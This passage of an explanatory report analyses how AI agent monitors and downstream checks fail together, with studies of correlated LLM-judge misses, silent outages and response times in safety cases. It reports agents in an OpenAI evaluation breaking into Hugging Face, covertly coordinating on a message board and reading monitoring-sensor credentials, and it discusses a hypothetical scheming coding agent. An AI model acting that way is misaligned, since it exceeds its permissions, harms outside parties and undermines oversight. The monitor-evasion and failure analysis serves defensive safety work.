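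| Accrual | An event that is unlikely in the short term becomes likely over time | A 1% monthly chance of losing all backups becomes 11% over a year and 45% over five years |
| Compounding | Harm appears only when another problem occurs | A deleted backup matters only once the live database fails |

The operators are descriptions that prompt an assessor to consider a mechanism, despite their mathematical name. The assessor still needs a method to calculate the mechanism's effect. Wisakanto and colleagues expect structured expert judgement to be the most common approach for steps that pass through society, because suitable data and models are often lacking.

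The framework therefore helps more with finding dependencies than with quantifying them. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for pathways that overlap, but say that the field still needs methods for modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. Their software was an early version in its first user tests.

### The inputs each method needs

| Method | Inputs |
|---|---|
| Beta-factor | Each check's miss rate, and the fraction of misses that comes from the shared cause |
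| Eckhardt–Lee | The share of cases at each level of difficulty, and the miss rate at each level |
| Littlewood–Miller | Each check's miss rate on every type of case, and how common each type is |
| Two-node Bayesian network | The monitor's miss rate, and the downstream check's miss rate after each result from the monitor |
| Markov model | The possible states, the rates of moving between them, and the joint miss rate in each state |
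| Simulation | Rules for how each component and person behaves, including timing |
| PRA for AI | Pathways to harm, with likelihood and severity bands and the reasons for them |

The share of each type of case has to reflect actual use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. It scores 94% on a test set with 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% with the numbers reversed. On the mix of cats and dogs in Germany, it would score 90.7%. If the invented company filled its test set with hard actions, it would need to weight the results by how often the agent proposes such actions in operation.

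### Precise answers from guessed inputs

A common objection to these models is that their precise outputs hide guessed inputs. The figure of 32.5 harms a year looks exact, but the company's original tests established only that each check misses 10% of harmful actions. The division into easy and hard actions is invented. If the overall miss rate stays at 10% and 100 actions remain hard, the answer still depends heavily on how hard they are:

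| Each check's miss rate on the 100 hard actions | Miss rate on the other 900 | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 |
| 30% | 7.8% | 14.4 |
| 55% | 5% | 32.5 |
| 70% | 3.3% | 50 |
| 100% | 0% | 100 |

One unmeasured input can therefore move the estimate of joint failure from its value under independence to the Fréchet upper bound. A safety case that reported only 32.5 would hide this, so the objection holds for single figures.

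Defenders of the models can reply that ranges and sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how much the answer changes) make the guesses visible. Sensitivity analysis can also make the company's task easier. If the company will accept 50 harms a year, it only needs to show that the miss rate on hard actions is below 70%, rather than find the exact rate. In the beta-factor model, it would need to show that β is below about 0.47. If it will accept only 20 harms a year, it would need to show that β is below about 0.12, which would probably require much stronger evidence.

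*Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) varies the dependence in another way, using a copula, a function that combines separate failure probabilities into a joint one. An adjustable parameter sets how strongly the failures are related. The paper applies this to safety and security failures in connected vehicles and proves that the joint failure probability rises with the parameter. An engineer using such a model can therefore find the lowest and highest results by calculating only the two ends of the parameter's range.

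Wisakanto and colleagues also use bands to avoid false precision. But the bands can become very wide when an assessor combines several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the probability of all three is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that people find it hard to distinguish between low probabilities, and that different assessors may reach different results.

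A range can also be a guess. If the company varied β between 0.05 and 0.15, it would report 14.0 to 22.2 harms a year, which looks careful but has no more evidence behind it than the estimate of 18.1. Even experienced engineers can set the limits too narrowly. In 2008 an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, released several tonnes of helium into its tunnel. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) reports that the helium flow was well above that of the worst accident an earlier risk analysis had considered credible.

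Varying β also doesn't test whether the beta-factor model is the right one. The company should therefore try more than one model and justify both ends of every range with evidence. If the company can't rule out complete overlap, the top of the range is still 100 harms a year, which is no better than the worst-case calculation.

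## Measuring whether checks fail on the same cases

The hypothetical company can narrow its estimate of 10 to 100 harms a year by running both checks on the same harmful actions and counting how many get past both. Computer scientists ran this kind of test on ordinary programs in the 1980s, and others have since run it on coding agents, language models and monitors for AI agents. In most of these experiments, failures overlapped far more than they would by chance. The main exception is a language model paired with a list of fixed rules, but the evidence doesn't show that their failures are independent.

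### Programs written by separate people

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. The reliability expected of this method depended on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote an anti-missile program that read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

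Every version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each version so that the tests wouldn't remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that two or more program versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times if they had failed independently. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

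About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others forgot one of the two angles, 0° and 180°, at which three points lie on a straight line. That mistake made one version fail on 231 inputs and another on 37. All 37 were among the 231, so the overlap was as large as it could be, equal to the Fréchet ceiling.

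Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier project. They cautioned that the result came from one small program and didn't show that N-version programming was useless.

### Programs written by coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with the original specification. They generated 69 programs using five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, of which 48 passed the entry tests. Those 48 programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

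Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. The other 21 form 210 pairs, and in 121 of those pairs both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Using a different coding tool helped only a little, as failures matched exactly in 55% of the pairs from different tools and 65% of the pairs from the same tool.

The most common mistake was drawing the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. Some rarer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles.

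The replication had 3.7 times as many joint failures as would be expected if the programs failed independently, compared with about 10 times in 1986. This ratio depends heavily on how often the programs fail, so the lower figure doesn't show that coding agents are more independent than students. The Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, 155 times the 2.7 expected under independence.

Redundancy still helped on average. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus tried every possible group of three programs with majority voting, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. But voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the improvement was much smaller at the 95th percentile, where a single program failed 429 times and a group failed 419 times.

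### Wrong answers that language models share

Multiple-choice tests allow a similar comparison between language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, as did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

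Newer results are similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), an October preprint, reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. This figure is closer to the company's situation, because either of its checks can block an action alone. All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6%.

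Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them, and when GPT-4.1 shared a mistake with a Claude model, both tended to be highly confident. The sample was small, and not every comparison reached statistical significance.

Most of these figures measure whether wrong answers match, but the company needs to know how often both checks miss the same harmful action. A monitor that can only block or allow has one way to miss a harmful action, so any two misses match automatically. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. If the company's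 two checks each miss 100 harmful actions, and 30 of those are the same, the result is 30 out of 170, or 18%. If the misses were independent, it would be 10 out of 190, or 5%.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

Developers often use one language model, called a judge, to grade the output of another. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine judges on 39 models and found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled its own. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right on 71% of questions and a Llama model right on 67%, but on a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

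The tendency remained after Goel and colleagues allowed for differences in accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because the judges had made some of the same mistakes. Developers have since replaced the models used in both studies, so the sizes of these effects may have changed.

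This is a reason to worry about a monitor that resembles the agent it watches. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes checking for the problem by dividing the monitor's miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes from an independent source. If the monitor missed 25% of the agent's mistakes and 10% of those from the independent source, the ratio would be 2.5. A ratio above 1 shows that the monitor does worse on this agent's mistakes, but not why. They may be harder for any monitor to recognise.

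### Fixed rules and model judges on the same agent actions

The published test closest to the invented company's problem is Yang's October 2026 preprint, which measured how checks on AI agents' actions fail together. It used 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 should be blocked, 379 allowed and 180 given only a warning. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for dangerous patterns. The other four were language-model judges: GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

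All five checks judged every action, so Yang could count the joint misses directly. Two of the pairs show the main result:

| Pair | Miss rates alone | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |

The judges' misses were significantly correlated in all six pairs of judges, but in none of the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Yang later added a DeepSeek model, and its misses overlapped with those of the other judges about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with each other.

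A likely explanation is that the rules match text without using a language model, whereas the judges predict what an action would do. But Yang compared only these two methods, so the result doesn't show how different two methods must be to fail on different cases.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Yang expresses the overlap as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers", which is the number of independent checks that would let through the same share of harmful actions. Each imaginary check has the typical miss rate of the real ones:

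equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(typical miss rate)

For two checks, the typical miss rate is the square root of the product of their miss rates. Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5%, so theirs is 10.5%. Their joint miss rate was 5.2%, so the calculation is:

ln(0.0518) ÷ ln(0.1054) = −2.96 ÷ −2.25 = 1.32

Two judges are therefore equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, while the rules and Opus together are equivalent to 2.06 independent checks. If the company's two checks each miss 10% of cases and both miss 3%, they are equivalent to 1.52 independent checks.

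The number can be misleading when the two checks have very different miss rates. With complete overlap, two equally good checks score 1, but an unequal pair scores more. Yang also tested a simple blocklist that missed 86% of harmful actions. It would score at least 1.83 with any of the judges even if it caught nothing that the judge missed. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible score for each pair next to the actual one.

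Two checks can also score high and still let a lot of harm through. If they are independent and each misses half of all harmful actions, they score 2, but a quarter of those actions get past both.

To see what a new check contributes, Yang counted the harmful actions it caught that all three judges in a group had missed. The totals over the four possible groups were 86 for the rules and 22 for a fourth judge. An extra set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but added nothing to this count because the judges had already caught the additional actions. The blocklist added nine. A company that compares products by their separate test scores could easily buy one that catches little its existing checks miss.

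### Referrals to a person

A check in Yang's study could also refer an action to a person for review. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more often than any other check. A referral counts as a catch in the two comparisons in the table above, but as a miss in the figures of 86, 22 and nine.

GPT-5.5 missed 1.4% of harmful actions when referrals counted as catches and 9.8% when they counted as misses. The number of harmful actions that both GPT-5.5 and Haiku missed was 6 under the first rule and 31 under the second. Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the counting rule, and in all five GPT-5.5 looked better when referrals counted as catches.

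The right count depends on whether someone reviews the action before it runs and decides correctly. Yang had no data on human reviewers. The invented company would have to measure whether its own engineer does this, and should report both counts until it has.

### The wrong version of a model

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one of the judges, but the service used Claude Opus 4.8 for 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the substitution was a field that recorded the model used for each call.

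The substitutions were also uneven across Yang's three test sets. Opus 4.8 judged 79% of the harmful actions in one set and 32% in another, so an apparent difference between sets could be a difference between versions. Yang had planned to keep only the answers from the more common version, but that would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions, so the main analysis keeps all the answers and a separate one splits them by version. The rules' misses showed little correlation with those of either version.

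The model version can greatly affect how many harmful actions a single check misses. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95, while Sonnet 4.6 missed 21. Even the same version could give different results when Yang changed how the actions were presented. In two runs recorded as Opus 4.8, the judge missed 48 and 72 harmful actions. The contrast between the rule pairs and the judge pairs held across these changes, which makes it more convincing than any particular miss rate.

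### Where the contrast might not hold

People and language models wrote the test actions, so they aren't a sample of what a working agent proposes. Most came from Yang's project, which also produced the rules. The team had tuned the rules on one of the three test sets and had added rules after seeing some of the failures in another.

The rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions on the set they weren't designed for, compared with about 6% on each of the other two. Even if the rules fail independently of the judge on that set, they let through about half of whatever the judge misses. The set has only 87 harmful actions, so Yang couldn't clearly separate the rule pairs from the judge pairs.

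Yang also tested the checks on another research team's collection of risky commands, and every check missed most of them. As before, the pairs of judges overlapped more than the pairs that included the rules. But the pairs that included the rules were now about halfway between complete overlap and independence, so the rules no longer looked independent.

Nobody in the study searched for actions that get past every check, as a real attacker might. Yang cites an earlier study of jailbreak defences in which an attacker did adapt, and failures were correlated in all 15 pairs of defences the researchers could measure. But those defences all depended on one target model, so the attacker may not have caused the correlation.

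Why the judges fail together is also unclear. They might do so only because some harmful actions are hard for all of them to catch, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model, or they might share a weakness from similar training. Yang estimated each action's difficulty from how many of the other checks missed it. Difficulty explained 31.8% to 61.8% of the excess joint misses, depending on which checks were used for the estimate and how referrals were counted. Yang concludes that the data can't show how much each cause contributes, and that the unexplained remainder isn't evidence of a shared weakness.

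### Why finding no correlation doesn't establish independence

A study can fail to find a correlation because there isn't one, or because it has too few cases. To support a claim of independence, researchers can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance how much dependence is small enough to ignore, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

Yang's main test used the odds ratio. Suppose the invented company's downstream check misses 30 of the 100 harmful actions that got past the monitor and 70 of the other 900. The odds of a miss are 30 to 70 in the first group and 70 to 830 in the second, which gives an odds ratio of about 5. Under independence it would be 1. Yang decided that a ratio between 0.5 and 2 would be close enough, and calculated these ranges with referrals counted as catches:

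| Rules paired with | 90% interval for the odds ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 to 10.02 |
| Haiku | 0.56 to 2.32 |
| Opus | 0.37 to 1.79 |
| Sonnet | 0.36 to 1.35 |

None of the intervals fits between 0.5 and 2, so the test failed for every pair. For three of the four pairs, the interval would have been too wide even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. The interval for GPT-5.5 is especially wide because the rules and GPT-5.5 missed only two cases in common.

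Yang had also planned a looser test, requiring a correlation coefficient between −0.3 and 0.3. All four rule pairs passed, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, a pair of judges with an odds ratio of 8.5. Yang rejected the test, having said in advance that the cut-off would be worthless if a clearly dependent pair could pass it.

GPT-5.5 missed only 8 harmful actions and Sonnet missed 95. Because these totals are so unequal, the correlation would have been only about 0.27 even if Sonnet had missed all 8 of the actions that GPT-5.5 missed, and the pair would still have passed the test.

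### A procedure for measuring joint misses

The company can avoid most of these problems by planning the measurement before it runs any checks:

1. **Decide what counts as a miss.** Include referrals and verdicts that arrive too late. If the right count is uncertain, report both.
2. **Collect harmful actions.** Use the mix that this agent proposes, and leave out any that staff used to tune a check. Remove labels and descriptions that give away the answer. In Yang's data, 126 of the 560 descriptions of harmful actions contained a giveaway word.
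3. **Run every check on every action.** This includes actions that another check has already blocked, because otherwise the company can't fill in all four cells of the table.
4. **Record the version that answered each call.** A setting that names a model doesn't prove that the service used it.
5. **Repeat some of the runs.** A language model may give a different verdict the next time. Judging actions one at a time changed about one in ten of the verdicts that Yang's judges had given in batches.
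6. **Count the joint misses.** Report them for each type of action as well as in total.
7. **Calculate an exact upper limit.** This is the highest joint miss rate that is still reasonably consistent with the count.
8. **Test the checks connected as they are in operation.** Running each check separately can't reveal a cascade like the one caused by the "cleared" stamp.

If the company has measured the joint miss rate, it can use that figure directly in its safety case without proving that the checks are independent. An odds ratio or a count of equivalent layers can help it choose which checks to combine, but neither measures how many harmful actions will get through.

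### How many test cases are enough

The upper limit in step 7 comes from the binomial distribution, which describes how many misses to expect in a random sample. Suppose a company tests *n* harmful actions and finds no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate were *r*, the probability of that result would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *r* that makes this probability 5%. For 129 actions, the limit is about 2.3%, since 0.977¹²⁹ is about 0.05.

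The figure of 129 comes from one of Yang's test sets, in which no harmful action got past both the rules and a judge. That sounds better than the 7 joint misses in 560 for the rules and Opus, but the limits are almost the same:

| Joint misses | Harmful actions tested | Observed rate | Upper 95% limit (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 129 | 0% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 560 | 1.25% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 4.7% |
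| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 1.2% |

Some reports give a two-sided interval instead, which leaves 2.5% in each tail. Its upper end is higher, about 2.6% for 7 in 560 and 2.8% for none in 129, so a safety case should state which kind of interval it uses.

These limits account only for sampling error. The 129 actions came from the set that Yang's team had used to tune the rules, so the result probably makes the rules look better than they are, and a larger sample of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

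Showing that the joint miss rate is very low takes a lot of testing. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, a company needs to test the checks on 299 harmful actions without a joint miss. For 0.1% it needs 2,995, and for 0.01% almost 30,000. A company that can't collect enough realistic cases will have to choose a cautious default.

The invented company tests its checks on 1,000 harmful actions. If it finds 30 joint misses, the one-sided upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 4%, or 40 harms a year. This is well below the Fréchet ceiling of 100, and calculating it requires no assumptions about why the checks fail together. The limit holds only while the agent, the checks and the mix of harmful actions stay as they were in the test.

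## Accounting for silent failures, slow responses and changed components

A measured joint miss rate applies only to the checks that were running and the components that were installed during the test. It doesn't account for a monitor that stops working without anyone noticing, an alarm that comes too late, or a component that someone replaces after the test. If the invented company's two checks fail independently, it should expect 10 harms a year, but silent outages alone can raise that figure to about 35.

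### A monitor that has stopped without anyone noticing

A monitor that has stopped reading actions produces no alerts, just as a working monitor might in a quiet week. A great deal of traffic can pass while a safeguard is off, as in the case described by The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. To find silent faults, engineers run a functional test at regular intervals, for example by sending the monitor a harmless imitation of a harmful action. If silent faults occur at a rate λ and the test runs every τ days, the share of time lost follows in four steps:

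1. The probability of a fault between two tests is about λτ.
2. The fault is equally likely to start at any point in the interval, so it lasts τ/2 on average before the test finds it.
3. The expected downtime per interval is therefore λτ × τ/2.
4. Dividing by the length of the interval, τ, gives λτ/2.

With one silent fault per 200 days and a test every 10 days, the monitor is down about 2.5% of the time. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer, 2010) also gives an exact formula, 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/λτ, which comes to 2.46% here. The approximation becomes less accurate as faults become more frequent or tests less frequent. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) treats its own approximate equations as valid only when λτ is below 0.1, and here λτ is 0.05.

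If the downstream check keeps working during an outage, the joint miss rate rises only from 1% to about 1.2%. But suppose both checks receive actions through the same piece of software, and actions go ahead unchecked when it stalls:

joint miss rate = 0.975 × 1% + 0.025 × 100% ≈ 3.5%

The company should then expect about 35 harms a year, even though the checks fail independently whenever they are running. Outages also raise the Fréchet ceiling, from 100 harms a year to about 122. More frequent tests help a lot:

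| Time between tests | Share of time down | Harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.01% | 10.1 |
| 1 day | 0.25% | 12.5 |
| 5 days | 1.25% | 22.4 |
| 10 days | 2.5% | 34.8 |

The company could also block every action that has no verdict, so that a stalled check would cause delays instead of harm. This wouldn't help if the monitor failed by marking every action "cleared".

A test that only checks whether the monitor is running would miss that fault too. Brissaud and colleagues call a test partial if it can find only some faults. In their example of oxygen sensors in a fire-prevention system, quick inspections every three months could find about 42% of faults, and a full test once a year found the rest. Suppose the company checks every day that the monitor is running, which reveals half of its faults, and sends it an imitation harmful action every 30 days. The monitor is then down about 3.9%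 of the time, almost entirely because of faults the daily check can't find.

*Controls and Machine Protection Systems* points out in its 2016 discussion of proof tests that very frequent testing increases the likelihood of human error. An engineer might, for example, switch the monitor to a test mode and forget to switch it back.

The fault rate is also uncertain. If the company bases it on a single outage in 200 days, the true rate could be nearly five times as high (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a monitor tested every 10 days would be down about 11% of the time, and the company should expect about 119 harms a year.

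### Outages that overlap because of the test schedule

Suppose the monitor and the downstream check run on separate software, and each has its own silent faults at the same rate and is down 2.5% of the time. Brissaud and colleagues show that if engineers test both at once, both are down together (λτ)²/3 of the time, or about 0.083%. Multiplying the two averages gives a lower figure, (λτ)²/4 or 0.0625%, because it ignores how the chance of a fault grows between tests. Both are almost certainly working just after a test, and they are most likely to be down together just before the next one, when each has had ten days in which to fail.

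Brissaud and Oliveira warn that engineers must calculate the system's failure probability at each moment and then average it, rather than averaging each part's probability first. If the company tested the two checks alternately, five days apart, both would be down together only about 0.052% of the time.

A fault that stops both checks matters more than separate faults. Brissaud and Oliveira calculate the fraction of time both checks are down because of such faults as βλ(τ/2 + 1/μ), where β is the share of faults that stop both and 1/μ is the average repair time. If β is 0.1 and repairs take a day, this fraction is 0.3%, over three times the fraction from separate faults. The repair term applies only if the system keeps running during the repair, so the company can remove it by suspending the agent whenever a test fails.

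### From the first alarm to the recall

Blocking an action before it runs leaves no time for it to cause harm. When an alarm comes after the action, the company has to detect the problem, decide what to do, shut the agent down and recall or undo what the agent has already done. The alarm prevents the harm only if the company finishes all four steps in time.

Suppose the company must restore a deleted database within 60 minutes, before the storage system overwrites it. Alerts reach the engineer in batches every 30 minutes, the decision takes 10 minutes, shutdown takes 5 and restoration takes 20. The total ranges from 35 to 65 minutes, depending on how long the alert waits. The average of 50 minutes is within the limit, but the response to one alert in six finishes too late. The true share could be higher, because an agent that is deleting many databases will also produce many alerts. The queue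 will then be longest when the most databases need restoring.

Deciding whether to act on an alert can take far longer than any other step in the response. In summer 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool had raised an alert on June 27, and staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. The on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Another internal team had seen an agent use the board a month earlier.

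Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. A second alert at OpenAI followed on July 19, and the next day, 23 days after the first alert, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledged in hindsight that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, though the June alert concerned the message board rather than an attack on another company. Because the monitor did raise an alarm in June, a safety case based only on whether it did so would have counted this as a success.

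The agents also read stored credentials for sensors in OpenAI's monitoring tool, Axios reports. An engineer mapping such a system should check whether an agent with those credentials could switch the sensors off, because its misbehaviour could then cause a silent outage.

Deciding in advance how to respond to warnings can save time when one occurs. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the effects of their actions, recommends linking every warning signal to a response, such as replanning, switching to a backup or stopping. But false alarms then automatically stop useful work.

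### Three timing problems in the RobotCorp trial

In the trial involving RobotCorp, a fictional robot maker, Barrett and colleagues first claimed that the company would take down the coding agent once it confirmed that the agent was scheming. They then found three problems with the timing.

The first was the delay between detection and response. Harmful code could reach a product before anyone had suspended the agent. The team therefore required every change to pass review before entering the product code, so that a slow review delays the code instead of letting it through. Some problems would appear only later, when software analysed the agent's contributions as a whole. RobotCorp would then quarantine everything the agent had contributed since the last version known to be clean. The team recorded a remaining doubt about the period between merge and quarantine, when the code is still in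 the build.

They proposed to measure this by setting off a real alarm and timing the suspension, checking whether the quarantine catches everything it should, and counting false alarms. They had not yet collected any of this evidence.

The second problem was that the agent could become more capable during the three months the claim covered. Tests on the first day are weak evidence about a version introduced a month later, so the team's rule was that a changed agent can't merge code until RobotCorp has tested it again. This works for changes that RobotCorp knows about. It is weaker if a supplier changes the model without notice, or if the agent accumulates notes that make it more effective while its listed configuration stays the same.

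The third problem was code already in shipped products. RobotCorp counts harm over the lifetime of each robot, and suspending the agent does not fix hidden faults in robots that customers already own. A confirmed detection would trigger an audit of every shipped version containing the agent's work, and a recall if necessary. The robots' physical limits would have to contain some of the remaining danger, and the team recorded the rest as residual risk. The invented company has a similar problem with permissions. If the agent gave an outsider access to customer files three weeks ago, suspending it today does not revoke that access.

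### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case can already be out of date when it is published. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the report Anthropic published in August 2026 covered events only up to July 15, and thinks a month is now a long time. In 2024, Buhl and colleagues included in their questions for further research when and how developers should update their safety cases after deployment.

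A dynamic safety case stays connected to data from the running system, and engineers revise it when the data contradict it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, credit the term to a 2015 paper by Denney, Pai and Habli and build on UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that requires safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false when the threshold has not been crossed.

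Lagging indicators record harm that has happened, such as the number of databases lost. Leading indicators give earlier warning, such as the share of live databases missing from the inventory. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The company should also not rely on the number of alerts from the monitor, because that number falls to zero when the monitor stops.

Joint misses are rare, so an indicator for them is harder to build. Suppose the company plants 100 imitation harmful actions a month and reviews its safety case if three or more get past both checks. If the joint miss rate is 1%, it will hold a needless review in about 8% of months. If the rate has risen to 3%, it will fail to notice the increase in about 42% of months. An indicator that tracks a known cause, such as an out-of-date inventory, can give a faster warning, but only about that cause.

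Ratiu and colleagues also propose indicators that check the other indicators. One triggers when a loss occurs even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold, which means the set needs more indicators. Another triggers when new violations arrive before staff have finished analysing earlier ones. The staff are then overloaded, and the company should restrict the system immediately. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet validated these indicators in practice.

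*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) turns indicators into a running measure of confidence. The method splits confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2). The paper's detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in tests, which gives a belief of about 0.956.

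With an ordinary statistical update, one more missed cone would lower the estimated success rate only from 95.62% to 95.58%. Herd and colleagues instead raise confidence gradually while the indicator stays within its limit, and shift belief to disbelief as soon as it doesn't. They deliberately chose caution, so the result isn't a probability of harm. They tested the method in a driving simulator and assumed that successive observation periods are independent, which would be wrong during a long outage.

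### Which changes invalidate which evidence

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim can "lapse without an obvious failure" and recommends an impact analysis after every safety-relevant change. Small changes may need only a few targeted tests, while a change in the system's core behaviour or in the hazards it faces may require a new evaluation. Better average performance isn't enough to justify an update, because the mistakes a better agent still makes can be the ones the monitor is worst at catching, as the driving-simulator experiment showed.

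Lee and colleagues suggest a top claim for each update, that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". Their supporting evidence includes a controlled update process, indicators within preset limits, and no statistically significant decline from the previous version. Finding no significant decline is weak evidence if the tests are small, because they could easily miss a real one. The comparison with the previous version also needs to cover the joint miss rate, since two checks can each perform as well as before and still begin to miss the same actions.

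Some monitors may be especially sensitive to changes in the model they watch. PulseAugur's *AI safety monitors show fragility after model updates, study finds*, an AI-generated summary of a research paper, reports that monitors reading a model's internal activity often became unreliable after the model was fine-tuned, but mostly stayed reliable when its numbers were stored at lower precision. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but it gives developers a reason to retest such monitors after fine-tuning.

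Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. *Update Opacity* (2026) explains that a change of intended purpose always counts, and that unplanned changes to accuracy or human oversight can count if they affect compliance. A provider can have some changes assessed in advance, such as periodic retraining within stated limits. A change that requires no new conformity assessment could still invalidate a joint miss rate.

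For the invented company, the main changes have these effects:

| Change | Evidence the company must renew | Evidence that may still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the agent or giving it new tools | Both miss rates and the joint miss rate | The monitor's outage rate |
| Replacing the monitor's base model | The monitor's miss rate, the joint miss rate and the search for shared causes | The downstream check's miss rate when tested alone |
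| Changing how the downstream check uses "cleared" stamps | The joint miss rate with the checks connected | The monitor's miss rate |
| Changing the source of the inventory | Both miss rates, the joint miss rate and the estimate of shared failures | Shutdown time |
| Updating the software that passes actions to both checks | The outage rate, and whether one fault stops both | Miss rates while the checks are running, after a short retest |
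| Changing who receives alerts | Decision and response times | Miss rates for actions blocked before they run |

Some of this work takes little effort if the company has kept its test actions. If it replaces only the downstream check, it can find the new joint miss rate by running the new check on the 100 actions the monitor missed, with the stamps and other conditions reproduced. But if it retrains the agent, it needs new test actions, because the old ones may no longer resemble what the agent proposes.

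The table is useful only if the company notices the change. A supplier may substitute another version of a model, as happened in Yang's tests. The company should therefore compare the version recorded for each call with the version named in its safety case, and start a review if they differ.

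## Combining doubts about the argument itself

After finding 30 joint misses among 1,000 test actions, the invented company can claim that at most 40 harms a year will get past both checks. This claim depends on other claims, for example that staff labelled the test actions correctly and that the agent still proposes the same kinds of action. The company may be fairly sure of each and still doubt that they are all true. Assurance 2.0 originally had two rules for combining such doubts into one figure. Both produce very low confidence for long arguments, and by the end of 2025 their inventors had stopped recommending them for general use.

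### How safe the system is, and how sure anyone is of that

Bloomfield and Rushby expect a safety case to include two judgements, one of how safe the system is and one of how confident people can be in that assessment. The figure of 40 harms a year is the first judgement, and the second could be that the company is 90% confident the figure is right, after allowing for every doubt it knows of.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this to a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow, and past predictions of sun have been right 19 times out of 20. That 95% measures the forecaster's reliability, and it would still apply if the forecast itself were a probability, such as a 70% chance of sun.

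It is possible to merge the two judgements into an overall risk:

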